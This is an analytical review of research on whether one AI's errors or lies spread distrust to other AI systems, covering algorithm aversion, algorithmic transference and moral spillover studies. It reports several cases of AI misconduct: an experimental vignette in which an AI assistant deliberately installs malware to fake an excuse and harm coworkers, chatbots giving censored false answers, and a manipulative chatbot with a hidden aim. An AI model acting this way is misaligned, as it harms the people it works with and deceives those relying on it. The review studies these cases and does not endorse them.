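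Education offers a partial precedent, since customers there also can't easily judge what they are buying. Victoria University of Wellington's *Report offers advice for avoiding 'crisis contagion'* gives the example of Trump University, which faced allegations of false and misleading advertising in 2016. The media drew links to other private, for-profit universities, which seemed open to the same temptations, but not to public universities, which were structured differently. Users might likewise distinguish commercial chatbots from ones run by a public body. But a government's name may not reassure everyone after America.gov stopped answering some questions about the president.

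If distrust of DeepSeek spread as it did in the evidence on cars, most of it would go to other Chinese systems, and American companies might benefit. But users would have to know which systems are Chinese. Daniel Laufer, whose advice the New Zealand university reports, says that companies can avoid distrust of their country's firms if their names don't sound as though they come from that country. "DeepSeek" and "Kimi" don't sound obviously Chinese to an English speaker. Products that companies elsewhere build on Chinese models would be even harder to recognize.

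The American gain is also less certain than the table suggests. Seo and Jang found that an outbreak at a minor chain can affect the leading chains, and many people may hear only that "AI" has been caught lying. Someone who has never used a chatbot, in particular, may not distinguish Chinese ones from American ones.

A change in a rival's user numbers is a poor guide to how much people trust it. In a hypothetical group of 100 chatbot users, 60 use the offending company's chatbot and 40 use its rivals' chatbots. After a lie, 12 people leave the offending company, of whom 6 move to rivals and 6 give up chatbots. Distrust also drives away 2 of the rivals' original 40 users. The rivals still end up with 44 users, 4 more than before, despite this loss.

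Now suppose the offender has only 5 of the 100 users. If one of them leaves, the rivals can gain at most one user, so they will lose users overall if 2 of their own 95 become too suspicious to stay. A dominant chatbot's rivals could therefore grow after a scandal that damages trust in all chatbots, while a minor chatbot's rivals could shrink after one that does much less damage. A researcher who looked only at usage would wrongly conclude that the second scandal did more damage to trust.

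### How chatbots differ from cars and burgers

After a scandal at one company, distrust of its honest rivals could last longer for chatbots than for carmakers or restaurants, unless users forget the scandal. A driver can often tell that a car has broken down, and a diner knows when a meal has made them ill, so innocent carmakers and restaurants can win customers back through ordinary use. An honest chatbot has more difficulty because a true answer and a convincing lie can look the same.

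Emissions are an exception among car features because drivers can't measure them while driving. Arway mentions the protection of personal data, which customers can't check either. Kashmiri and colleagues found that shares in competing US retailers did worse than expected after thieves stole customer data from the retailer Target in 2013. Investors and customers may react differently, but the result suggests that a scandal can affect rivals even when people can't inspect the product.

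A recall also ends when the company removes the bad butter or replaces the faulty part, which gives people a clear reason to think the danger has passed. But the maker of a censored model can change its answers overnight without telling anyone, so a user who gets a true answer about Liu Xiaobo today can't be sure of getting one tomorrow.

Finally, buying a car is a single expensive choice between makes, whereas people can use several chatbots on the same day, often for free. A user who distrusts ChatGPT after a scandal at DeepSeek might keep using it but compare its answers with Gemini's or stop asking it about politics, and car sales figures can't be used to predict such partial reactions.

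## Whether one algorithm's error lowers trust in other algorithms

Car buyers who turned away from BMW after the Volkswagen scandal were judging one company by another, and AI users can do the same with algorithms, whoever owns them. In this research, "algorithm" means anything from a simple statistical formula to a modern AI system. The best-known experiments tested how people's confidence in an algorithm changes when they see it make mistakes. Later experiments tested whether seeing those mistakes also lowers their confidence in other algorithms.

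### Confidence in the algorithm that erred

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and they had to choose whether it would depend on a statistical model's predictions or a person's. The person was the participant, except in one experiment, where it was someone who had done the task before.

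In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly varied what participants saw before choosing. One group saw the model's practice predictions along with the correct answers, one saw the person's, one saw both, and one saw neither. In the remaining experiment, everyone saw both.

Human errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's for the students and 90 to 97 percent larger for the airline passengers. But participants who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it than participants who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen the model beat the person, although in one experiment that difference was not statistically significant.

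Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs better. To explain their results, Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. In their first experiment, confidence in the algorithm averaged about 3.1 on a 5-point scale among participants who had not seen its predictions and 2.6 among those who had. The person made larger errors than the algorithm, but seeing them clearly reduced confidence in the person in only one of the four experiments that tested this.

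Some of the lost confidence may simply be disappointment. In the largest experiment, participants with no practice rounds expected the model to give the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, when the true figure was about 6. Participants who had seen only the model's predictions expected 15. Expectations of the person fell from 17 to 8, when the true figure was about 2. Expectations on this question fell by about half for both, but they started higher for the model.

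Blatant mistakes seem especially damaging to trust. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman ran four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. Participants relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes, and in the first experiment this effect was weaker when the researchers increased participants' expertise. If a chatbot calls Liu Xiaobo a Japanese weapons scientist, the mistake is blatant only to people who have heard of him.

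People might also become more tolerant of algorithms' errors as algorithms become more familiar. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies, with 1,199 participants in total, on how people's judgments of errors depend on what they see as the conventional way to do a task. If convention matters, users may forgive a chatbot's mistakes more readily once asking a chatbot is the normal way to look something up.

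Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants only about the model whose mistakes they had seen, so their experiments don't show whether distrust spread to other models. Older research on operators who use several automated aids at once had examined whether a faulty aid reduces reliance on a reliable one, and sometimes found that it does.

### From one state's algorithm to another's

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether people generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Preregistering a study means recording the plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder for researchers to report only the results they like.

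In Study 1a, participants read a version of a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week from the state of Arkansas. In 2016 the state used an algorithm to recalculate her hours, and the algorithm cut them to 32 without explanation. Half of the participants read the same story with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". Everyone then rated how likely it was that an algorithm used by Kentucky (or a person, for those who had read about a person) would also make wrong calculations.

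Most of the other studies kept this format and changed the failure. The table gives the average predictions in eight of them, on a scale from 1 (unlikely to fail) to 7 (likely to fail).

| Study | What went wrong | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Cuts to home care | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 1b | Wrong social security payments | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
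| 1c | False accusations of benefit fraud | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 2 | Wrong unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| 6a | Wrong disability benefits | 299 | 5.32 | 4.77 | 0.35 |
| 6b | Wrong benefits for poor families | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| 6c | Mishandled consumer complaints | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
| 8 | Failures in preventing child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

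In every study, participants read about a failure by either an algorithm or a person, then rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. Those who read about an algorithm gave higher ratings, which Longoni and colleagues call algorithmic transference. Studies 1b and 6a used nationally representative samples of Americans and both produced an effect of d = 0.35, which is probably the best estimate for the US public. This effect is modest. A randomly chosen participant who had read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than one who had read about a person about 60 percent of the time.

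The participants in Study 1c worked or had trained in computing and other technology fields, and their results were almost the same as everyone else's. In Study 2, participants also took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and high scorers showed as much transference as low scorers. Knowing how algorithms work may not help much here, because a person can understand them and still not know whether Kentucky bought its algorithm from the same company as Arkansas.

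People's feelings about technology mattered more than their knowledge. In Study 4, 400 participants first rated how much they agreed with statements about technology, such as that it always seems to fail at the worst possible time. Those who were more uncomfortable with technology showed more transference, and there was no clear effect among people who scored below 3.17 on the 5-point scale. The average score was 3.41, so a large minority of participants scored below 3.17. Since the researchers measured discomfort and did not vary it, something else about these people could explain the difference.

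Study 7 bears most directly on AI companies because it added a brand to the comparison. The 299 participants read about a scandal over wrongly calculated unemployment benefits and then judged another algorithm, another person or another brand. Predicted failure was 5.14 for the algorithm, 4.46 for the person and 4.21 for the brand. The gap between the algorithm and the brand (d = 0.71) is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the person and the brand could be.

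Longoni and colleagues contrast this result with the research on brand scandals that began with Roehm and Tybout. They argue that a scandal spreads less between brands when people think humans caused it. Participants in Study 7 mostly attributed the brand's scandal to people, rating it 5.97 on a scale from 1 (algorithms made the decisions) to 7 (people did). They rated the algorithm's scandal 1.26.

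DeepSeek is both a brand and an algorithm, so Study 7 doesn't settle which of these results would apply to it. By this theory, a false answer should lower trust in other AI systems more if the news presents it as the behavior of an AI than as a company's decision to censor.

### Why people generalize more from algorithms

Longoni and colleagues base their explanation on the out-group homogeneity effect, an old finding in social psychology. People see members of groups they don't belong to as more alike than members of their own, whether the groups are nationalities, religions or professions. If people think of algorithms as an out-group, they should see them as much alike and so treat one algorithm's failure as informative about the rest.

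To check the first step, the researchers asked 300 people how far various algorithms and human employees belonged to the same group as themselves. Algorithms averaged 1.86 out of 7 and human employees 5.34. This supports the out-group explanation less than it seems to, because most people would also say that a kettle doesn't belong to their group, and they can think kettles are alike without seeing them as a social out-group. The perception that algorithms are alike could still matter a great deal even if the out-group explanation for it is wrong.

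After participants in Study 2 predicted whether another algorithm or person would fail, they rated how similar the algorithms (or people) doing such work across the country were to each other. Similarity ratings averaged 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people, a difference of nearly one standard deviation.

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Reading about an algorithm instead of a person raised predicted failure by 0.67 points. An estimated 0.48 points of this, or nearly three quarters, came through perceived homogeneity, the belief that algorithms are alike. The remaining 0.19 points were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

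Mediation analysis can't establish that the belief came first. Participants rated similarity after they had predicted a failure, so some may have called algorithms similar to justify their prediction. A general suspicion of algorithms could also have raised both ratings.

A rival explanation is that people blame a clerk's mistakes on a bad day and an algorithm's on something permanent in how it works. Study 2 included questions meant to test this and found no support for it. However, the questions were about why the algorithm or person had carried out the task, such as whether the motivation was intrinsic or extrinsic, and not about why the calculations had gone wrong. Participants are unlikely to have known what an algorithm's intrinsic motivation would be. The rival explanation therefore remains open, and it is close to sound reasoning, since a lasting cause is more likely than a bad day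 to be present in other systems.

Study 3 is better evidence for homogeneity because the researchers changed how similar participants thought the algorithms were. Half of the 403 participants read that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common.

| | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| No information about differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
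| Told that the group's members differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The information lowered predicted failure for algorithms by 0.64 points and made no difference for people, whom participants presumably already thought of as varied. One sentence in the paper gives the change for algorithms in the wrong direction, but the averages show a decrease. Longoni and colleagues conclude that transference disappeared, though it would be safer to say that it shrank a lot. The remaining gap of 0.19 points is not statistically significant, but with about 100 people per group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6.

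Participants also read an explicit statement that these algorithms would be hard to put in one homogeneous group, so some may have worked out what answer the researchers expected. An honest AI company would find it harder to achieve the same effect, because participants got the information as plain fact from a neutral source, whereas users have reason to doubt a company that says its chatbot is nothing like the one in the news.

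If the out-group explanation is right, American users may see Chinese chatbots as especially alike, both as algorithms and as foreign products, since psychologists have also documented the effect for nationality. They would then extend their distrust from DeepSeek to Kimi more readily than from ChatGPT to Gemini, even if they knew nothing about Chinese censorship law. None of the 13 studies varied the origin of an algorithm, so this is still a guess.

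Human supervision also lowered people's predictions of algorithmic failure. In Study 5, with 304 participants, some people read that a Michigan algorithm had miscalculated disability benefits, then judged an Ohio algorithm that would assist a person making the final decision. Predicted failure was 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone and 4.60 for a person deciding alone.

Longoni and colleagues count this as a second way to eliminate transference, on the theory that people don't see a person working with an algorithm as an out-group. More simply, participants may have been just as suspicious of the Ohio algorithm but expected the official checking its calculations to correct any mistakes. Either way, the result should not reassure chatbot companies much, because nobody checks a chatbot's answer before the user reads it.

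### The missing comparison

After reading about a failure, participants in these studies predicted more failures from a second algorithm than from a second person. No group gave ratings without first reading about a failure, so the studies can't show how much the news changed anyone's mind.

The difference could have existed before people read the news. To use hypothetical ratings, suppose that people who had read nothing would have rated both an algorithm and a person at 4.50. The story in Study 1a would then have raised the rating more for the algorithm. But if they would have rated the algorithm at 5.00 instead, the story would have had about the same effect on both.

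| | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the story (Study 1a) | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Increase if both started at 4.50 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Increase if the algorithm started at 5.00 and the person at 4.50 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The researchers anticipated part of this problem. From Study 2 onward, they told some participants that between 35 and 40 percent of benefit calculations are inaccurate, to give everyone the same starting point. But the text didn't specify whether people or algorithms made those calculations, so a participant who took the figure to describe human clerks would still have had to guess how often algorithms make mistakes.

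Other evidence on the starting point is mixed. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who had seen no predictions trusted the model more than the person. If the same were true of benefit calculations, the news would have changed opinions of algorithms by even more than the table's first possibility suggests. Study 3 also supports real transference, since people who merely disliked algorithms should have continued to dislike them after learning that algorithms differ from one another.

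The results on willingness to apply for benefits suggest the opposite. In Studies 6a to 6c, participants also rated how likely they would be to apply for help if their own state used an algorithm (or a person) to handle claims. Those who had read about an algorithm were 0.5 to 1 point less willing on a 7-point scale. In Study 8, trust in a second police department averaged 2.52 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person.

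These effects matter because someone who doesn't apply for a benefit loses money. But in Studies 6a to 6c, people's predictions of failure accounted for only about 25 to 30 percent of the difference in willingness to apply. Much of the rest may come from a preference for having a human decide about one's income, which people could hold without having read about a faulty algorithm.

A four-group study, with a control group for each kind of offender, would resolve this. Detecting a difference in transference of d = 0.35 with 80 percent power would require about 1,025 people in all, fewer than a third of the participants in Longoni and colleagues' 13 studies. Researchers should also ask participants about the algorithm that failed, to calculate a spillover ratio.

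The human comparison also has a weakness, because one clerk, unlike one algorithm, can't plausibly calculate benefits for a whole state. In Study 1b, participants in the human condition read that a single poorly trained person was pushing people across Britain into poverty. Some may have doubted this, or decided that such a disastrous employee must be a rare exception. A badly designed training course for clerks would have been a fairer comparison, because it could affect as many decisions as an algorithm and other states might use the same course.

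### Whether the inference is a mistake

The subtitle of Longoni and colleagues' paper claims that people "overgeneralize". They reason that government agencies build their own algorithms or buy them from various contractors, so the algorithms are unlikely to resemble each other. That reasoning is fair for benefit systems, but participants in most of the studies had no way to know where the algorithms came from. People who don't know whether two states share a supplier should allow for the possibility that they do.

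Distrusting several companies can be reasonable when they share a supplier, as in the paper's own commercial example. The retailer Best Buy hired The Retail Equation, whose algorithm scored shoppers and limited how much they could return. It wrongly barred many customers, and the resulting lawsuit also named other retailers that used the same provider. Longoni and colleagues offer this as a sign that one faulty algorithm can harm other companies. But customers who also distrusted the other retailers were not overgeneralizing, because the problem came from the provider they shared.

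Leading chatbots fall between these two cases. Different companies build them, but the studies by Kim, Garg and colleagues and by Hossain and colleagues found that their errors are correlated. A user who catches one chatbot in an honest error and expects others to make similar errors may therefore be reasoning well. Longoni and colleagues' studies can't show how much generalization would be too much, because they compare algorithms with people, not with a correct answer.

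All of their scenarios also give the second algorithm the same task as the first, either calculating benefits or handling complaints. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a faulty benefits algorithm would make people distrust a chatbot.

Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, designed an experiment to test whether one algorithm's poor performance makes people avoid unrelated algorithms. Participants do several tasks, with help from different algorithms. The abstract of this short conference paper describes the design and theory but gives no results.

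Richardson and colleagues propose a mechanism other than perceived homogeneity, which they call human-AI collective efficacy. This is roughly a person's belief in what people and AI can achieve together. Someone who has struggled with a bad translation tool might conclude that working with AI isn't worthwhile, and then avoid a navigation app without thinking that the two are alike. They also expect the effect to depend on divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. If they are right about the mechanism, telling users that AI systems differ would help less than it did in Study 3, and a good experience with any AI system might help more.

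### When people excuse the company

In experiments, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that people judge a company less harshly when its algorithm makes a harmful mistake than when its employees do, which seems at first to contradict algorithm aversion.

In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an invented investment company. Some read that a mistake by its algorithm or a manager had cost customers money. Others read only that the company reduced customers' risks with the help of its algorithms or employees. Participants then rated the company on a 7-point scale.

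| | No mistake | Mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 5.55 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| Person | 5.31 | 3.63 | 1.68 |

Unlike the benefit studies, this study includes a comparison without a mistake. In that comparison, people liked the company about equally whether it used algorithms or employees, so they were not simply fonder of companies that use algorithms. The figures probably exaggerate the damage in both rows, though, because the texts without a mistake were flattering rather than neutral.

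A later experiment with 251 people tested the reason. Participants read about a real recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles over faulty cruise control and were told that either an algorithm or employees had caused the fault. They thought the algorithm was less capable than employees of things like planning and telling right from wrong, and held it less responsible. They also rated the company slightly higher when the algorithm was at fault (4.59) than when employees were (4.17). Differences in perceived capability and responsibility accounted for part of the gap in ratings.

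If that is the reason, people should be harsher when an algorithm seems more human, and they were. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi tested four features that might have this effect. The table shows how people rated the company or university after each mistake.

| Feature | Algorithm without the feature | Algorithm with the feature | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human name, "Charles" | 4.25 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
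| Learns from data | 4.76 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Interacts with the customer | 3.82 | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| Makes subjective judgments | 4.46 | 3.76 | 4.28 |

(In the last two rows, the person was also interacting with customers or making subjective judgments.) The algorithm's advantage over a person disappeared with any of the first three features and reversed with the fourth. In the experiment with the fourth feature, a university had wrongly rejected Asian American applicants, and people thought worse of the university when an algorithm had misjudged the applicants' personalities than when employees had.

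A modern chatbot has all four features. It may have a human name, as Claude does, it has learned from data, it converses with users, and users ask it for opinions and advice. So the leniency that Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found for plain algorithms would probably not help a company whose chatbot had misled people. The experiment on interaction comes closest to that case, because customers complained that a fashion retailer's stylist had misled them into buying expensive clothes that didn't suit them. When the stylist was an algorithm that chose the clothes with the customer, people rated the retailer no higher than when the stylist was human.

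The experiments included no questions about any other company or algorithm. Still, they suggest how people could largely forgive a company for an error but trust other algorithms less. If people excuse the company because "the algorithm did it", the company loses less trust, but by Longoni and colleagues' account other algorithms lose more. An honest competitor with a similar product could then lose trust because of another company's mistake.

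The two lines of research also conflict on human supervision. In Longoni and colleagues' Study 5, people expected fewer errors from an algorithm when a person had the final decision. But when Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi told 368 people how Fiat Chrysler would prevent another algorithm error, those who read about more supervision by managers rated the company lower (4.13) than those who read about more technological supervision (4.71). The Ohio benefits office had made no mistake, whereas Fiat Chrysler had, and the extra managers may have reminded people that someone should have been watching already. Human supervision may therefore help a company that has made no mistake more than one that has.

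### From errors to lies

Longoni and colleagues' scenarios describe wrong decisions that nobody intended, and the researchers chose cases in which the error was beyond dispute. By contrast, somebody wanted a politically censored answer to be wrong or incomplete, and users may disagree about whether it is.

The results of Study 7 suggest that a lie by one AI system would lower trust in other systems less than an error would. The scandal that people blamed on an algorithm made them more pessimistic about others of its kind than the scandals they blamed on people did, and a deliberate lie needs a person or an institution that wanted it told. People treat dishonesty as strong evidence of bad character, but that evidence concerns the one who lied. A user who blames the Chinese government or DeepSeek's managers for a censored answer may distrust them deeply and still have no complaint against AI.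 The same user might take an honest but absurd error as proof that AI doesn't work.

This depends on users knowing, or correctly guessing, that a human was behind the answer. Other users may take the lie for an honest error or blame the chatbot itself. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) examines whether people carry that kind of moral judgment from one AI to others.

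## Whether one AI's wrongdoing changes how people judge all AIs

People may not think an algorithm has behaved immorally when it harms someone by miscalculating their benefits, but they may see deliberate deception differently. Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis studied what they call moral spillover, in which a moral judgment of one individual extends to others. Earlier research had found it among humans. In one study, people held a criminal's biological relatives morally responsible for the crime.

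*The AI Double Standard* reports two preregistered experiments. Unlike the studies of algorithmic transference, these had a control group that read about no wrongdoing, and participants rated both the offender and its group. Together, these features make it possible to calculate spillover ratios.

### An assistant that sabotages its coworkers

In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. About half read that the assistant was an AI chatbot, and the rest read that it was a human. In every version, the assistant's department had an important deadline.

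In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto the company's equipment so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This badly disrupted its coworkers' work, and many of them were scolded for poor performance. In the neutral version, the assistant followed standard procedure to download specialized software and did its job, and nobody was harmed.

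The sabotage is closer to a lie than a miscalculation is, because the assistant does it to create a false excuse for being late. But it also does serious damage, while the neutral assistant does none. The assistant never downloads the malicious software by accident in any version, so the experiment can show that judgments of harmful dishonesty spread, but not that they spread further than judgments of an equally harmful mistake.

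Participants then rated the assistant on three 7-point scales. The first averaged six questions about how likely it was to act immorally, for example by doing something illegal after an authority figure had told it not to. The second averaged six questions about how likely it was to act well, for example by saving someone in danger at some risk to itself. Both sets covered the same six areas of morality, including harm, fairness and loyalty. The third scale measured how much moral concern participants thought the assistant deserved, using statements such as one that AIs deserve respectful treatment. Participants also rated the assistant's group, either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general, on the same scales.

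The second experiment, with 684 Americans, used the same story with three changes. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, which people in a pilot study had found neither very human nor very machine-like. The groups being rated became "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general", and every participant rated both, whichever kind of assistant they had read about.

### How far the blame spread

The table shows the average immorality ratings. Different people read the neutral and immoral versions, so each change is a difference between randomly assigned groups.

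| Offender and group | Offender: neutral, immoral | Group: neutral, immoral | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: a chatbot; chatbot assistants | 2.63, 4.53 | 2.74, 3.93 | 1.19 / 1.90 = 0.63 |
| Study 1: a human; human assistants | 2.67, 5.30 | 2.67, 3.49 | 0.82 / 2.63 = 0.31 |
| Study 2: an AI; AIs in general | 2.38, 5.17 | 2.51, 3.61 | 1.10 / 2.79 = 0.39 |
| Study 2: a human; humans in general | 2.70, 5.58 | 4.05, 4.15 | 0.10 / 2.88 = 0.03 |

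One AI's sabotage made people think worse of chatbot assistants and, in the second experiment, of AIs in general. Both effects are large, at a little over d = 0.8 when estimated from the published standard errors. The same standard errors give 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 0.45 to 0.80 for the first AI ratio and 0.29 to 0.50 for the second.

The AI ratio is lower in the second experiment mainly because people condemned Ezal more strongly than they condemned the unnamed chatbot in the first. The damage to the group was almost the same, at 1.10 points compared with 1.19. So there is little sign that people blamed the group less when it widened from chatbots to all AIs, although other changes between the experiments could have hidden a decrease.

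A human assistant's sabotage also damaged the reputation of human assistants, but it had no clear effect on the reputation of humans in general. This contrast, the double standard in the paper's title, appears only in the second experiment. In the first, Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference between the spillover to chatbot assistants and to human assistants (p = 0.07). But the gap was 0.37 points, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.76, so a sizable difference is still possible.

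The first experiment's ratios depend on averages that the paper's text contradicts. According to the text, the sabotage raised the chatbot's own immorality rating more than the human's. The averages show the reverse, a rise of 1.90 points for the chatbot and 2.63 for the human. If the text is right and the averages are swapped, the ratios become 0.45 for AI and 0.43 for humans, and the difference almost disappears.

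The averages are more likely to be right. Ratings for good conduct also fell further for the human offender (2.12 points) than for the chatbot (0.87), and the text matches the averages on that scale.

The good-conduct ratings also give ratios of 0.63 and 0.31, once another apparent error is corrected. The averages printed for the two groups' neutral versions appear to be swapped, because they match the overall averages only when exchanged. With that correction, good-conduct ratings fell by 0.55 points for chatbot assistants and 0.65 for human assistants. In the second experiment, the printed good-conduct figures for AIs are also inconsistent, and no simple swap fixes them. The immorality ratings in that experiment are consistent, so they are a better basis for a ratio.

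### Why humans in general escaped the blame

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied, an explanation called perceived homogeneity. They didn't test it, since neither experiment asked participants how similar they thought the members of each group were. Comparing the experiments can't isolate this explanation either, because the name, the wider groups and the request to rate both groups were all introduced together, and any of them could have stopped the blame from reaching humans in general.

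The category "humans, in general" is also hard to compare with AI systems, because it includes the participants, their families and everyone they have ever met. A profession would be a closer match. People who learn that one journalist made up a story may well think worse of journalists, but not of humans in general. In the first experiment, blame did spread from one human assistant to the others.

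Another explanation, suggested by the averages, is that participants may have already expected humans to behave badly fairly often, so one more dishonest person didn't surprise them. Those who read the neutral story rated humans in general 4.05 for immorality, but AIs only 2.51. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants rated AIs lower (3.61) than humans (4.15), so the "double standard" is a difference in how much one offender changed people's opinions.

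Lack of experience with AIs could produce the same pattern. Suppose someone's opinion of AIs comes from 5 systems, one of which behaved badly, and their opinion of humans comes from 1,000 people, 200 of whom did. Adding one offender to each group raises the share of bad AIs from 20 to 33 percent, but the share of bad humans only from 20 to 20.1 percent. This person would be reasonable to change their opinion of AIs more, even if they think AIs vary as much as humans do.

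Manoli and colleagues also mention inexperience with AI as a possible reason. In both experiments, participants' direct contact with AIs averaged about 2.3 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily). If inexperience is the reason, one AI's wrongdoing should affect opinions of other AIs less as people use more AI systems. If the reason is that AIs seem alike, more use would weaken the effect only if it taught people that the systems differ.

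In four experiments reported in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026), Dai, Wang and colleagues found that people generalized more from an AI's error to other AIs than from a comparable human error to other people. This appeared to be because people believed that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. That belief explains why they would expect the same AI to fail again. To expect a different AI to fail, they must also believe that AIs are alike enough to share the same weakness.

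How an honest AI company should respond depends on the explanation. If people mainly believe that AIs are all alike, the company should show how its system differs from the deceptive one. If they mainly think that AI can't learn, showing that its system corrects its errors would work better. And if they simply have little experience of AI, a long record of good conduct may help more than either.

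### Moral character and belief in answers

None of the three main scales measures whether people believe what an AI tells them, and participants never had to decide whether to follow an AI's advice. Biswas and colleagues say that participants generalized distrust to all AI systems, but someone might think AIs more capable of betraying coworkers and still accept a chatbot's answer about the boiling point of water.

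The result still matters for trust, because people who expect AIs to cheat have a reason to doubt AI answers when they think somebody gains from misleading them. The scales would therefore probably predict distrust of an AI's motives better than distrust of its competence.

The story also gave participants few targets for blame. The assistant had no stated maker or country of origin, so they couldn't confine their distrust to one company or to Chinese systems. The only group they could condemn was the one in the questions, which included the offending assistant. There was also no hint that a human had wanted the sabotage, whereas somebody does want a censored chatbot to give false answers.

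For these reasons, 0.39 probably overestimates how far a lie by a named chatbot would damage opinions of all AIs. Its closeness to the 0.36 in the Bayesian example in which no censorship law applies doesn't show that participants judged AIs correctly, because the 0.36 came from invented probabilities and the 0.39 from a 7-point scale of moral character.

Two features of the experiments could have affected the result in either direction. Participants only read about the wrongdoing, and a real victim might react more strongly. The story was also strange, since a chatbot has no obvious reason to want an excuse for late work, and about 18 percent of the people recruited failed a question about whether the assistant was an AI or a human. Manoli and colleagues excluded them, as planned, but because the question came after the story, the exclusions could have left slightly different kinds of people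 in the groups.

Participants also gave their ratings right after reading. Manoli and colleagues recommend asking again weeks or months later to see whether the damage lasts.

General cynicism is unlikely to explain why people judged AIs more harshly. Reading about sabotage might have put people in a bad mood and lowered their opinion of everyone. But in the second experiment, those who read about an AI also rated humans, and Manoli and colleagues got consistent results in a further analysis that took these ratings into account.

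### An AI label without any wrongdoing

A much larger experiment found little spread, but the AI in it had done nothing wrong. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income that looked like a page from BBC News. For about half of the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

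The researchers also varied at random whether participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and whether their article gave only the arguments in favor of the policy. The table shows the effect of the label across all these versions.

| Rating | Scale | Effect of the label | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the article | 5-point | −0.163 | below 0.001 |
| Interest in learning about the policy | 4-point | −0.096 | below 0.01 |
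| Support for the policy | 5-point | −0.022 | 0.616 |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | 5-point | −0.014 | 0.742 |

People trusted the article a little less when they thought ChatGPT had written it, but contrary to Wang and colleagues' prediction, they didn't become more worried about online news in general. The estimate is fairly precise, since the confidence interval rules out an increase in worry of more than about 0.07 points.

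That precision is less useful than it seems for estimating how far distrust spreads, because the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy so little. If people's concern had risen by 0.39 times that fall, the ratio for AIs in general in Manoli and colleagues' second experiment, it would have gone up by only 0.06 points, which is still inside the confidence interval. A lie that lowered trust in the offending AI by a full point could noticeably affect trust in other AIs even at the same ratio.

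Also, nobody told participants that the article was false. The label only identified its author, so it gave them no evidence that the author deceives people. Labels that call a text misinformation come closer to giving such evidence, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which those labels did reduce trust in unrelated information. Their own question about misinformation covered online news from any source, including human journalists, so someone could have lost trust in Claude and Gemini without changing their answer.

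The label's effect also depended on how familiar people were with AI. It was 0.16 points weaker among participants who had first read the explanation of generative AI, which implies a loss of roughly 0.08 points for them and 0.24 for the rest. Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. The same label might do less damage now, but greater familiarity with AI might not make a lie less damaging, because it gives people no reason to excuse deception.

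### The missing test with two chatbots

No known experiment has directly tested whether people who catch one chatbot lying then rely less on another. Several studies come close, but each lacks a lie, a second chatbot or a measure of what people do.

Smith and colleagues' experiment included only one chatbot, which was manipulative, but the warning labels were assigned at random, which allows a limited estimate of spillover. After everyone had learned the chatbot's hidden aim, participants who had seen the labels were 0.82 points less inclined to act on its advice than those who hadn't. Their willingness to act on AI assistants' advice without checking had fallen by only 0.10 points more than the other group's. This second difference is about 12% of the first and could be due to chance.

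The labels had a clearer effect on opinions of AI assistants' motives. Belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell by 0.37 points more among people who had seen the labels, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the manipulation as it happened therefore seems to have added a lot of distrust of that chatbot, some suspicion of AI assistants' motives and little reluctance to use their advice. These figures leave out any distrust that the final disclosure caused in both groups. The two questions about advice also differed, since only one mentioned acting without checking.

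Participants in that experiment couldn't switch to another assistant and had to send at least seven messages. Even with the labels visible, about 40 percent of their messages just continued the conversation, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues recommend that future studies let people leave and record when and why they do. Recording where they go next would show whether they had given up on one chatbot or on all of them.

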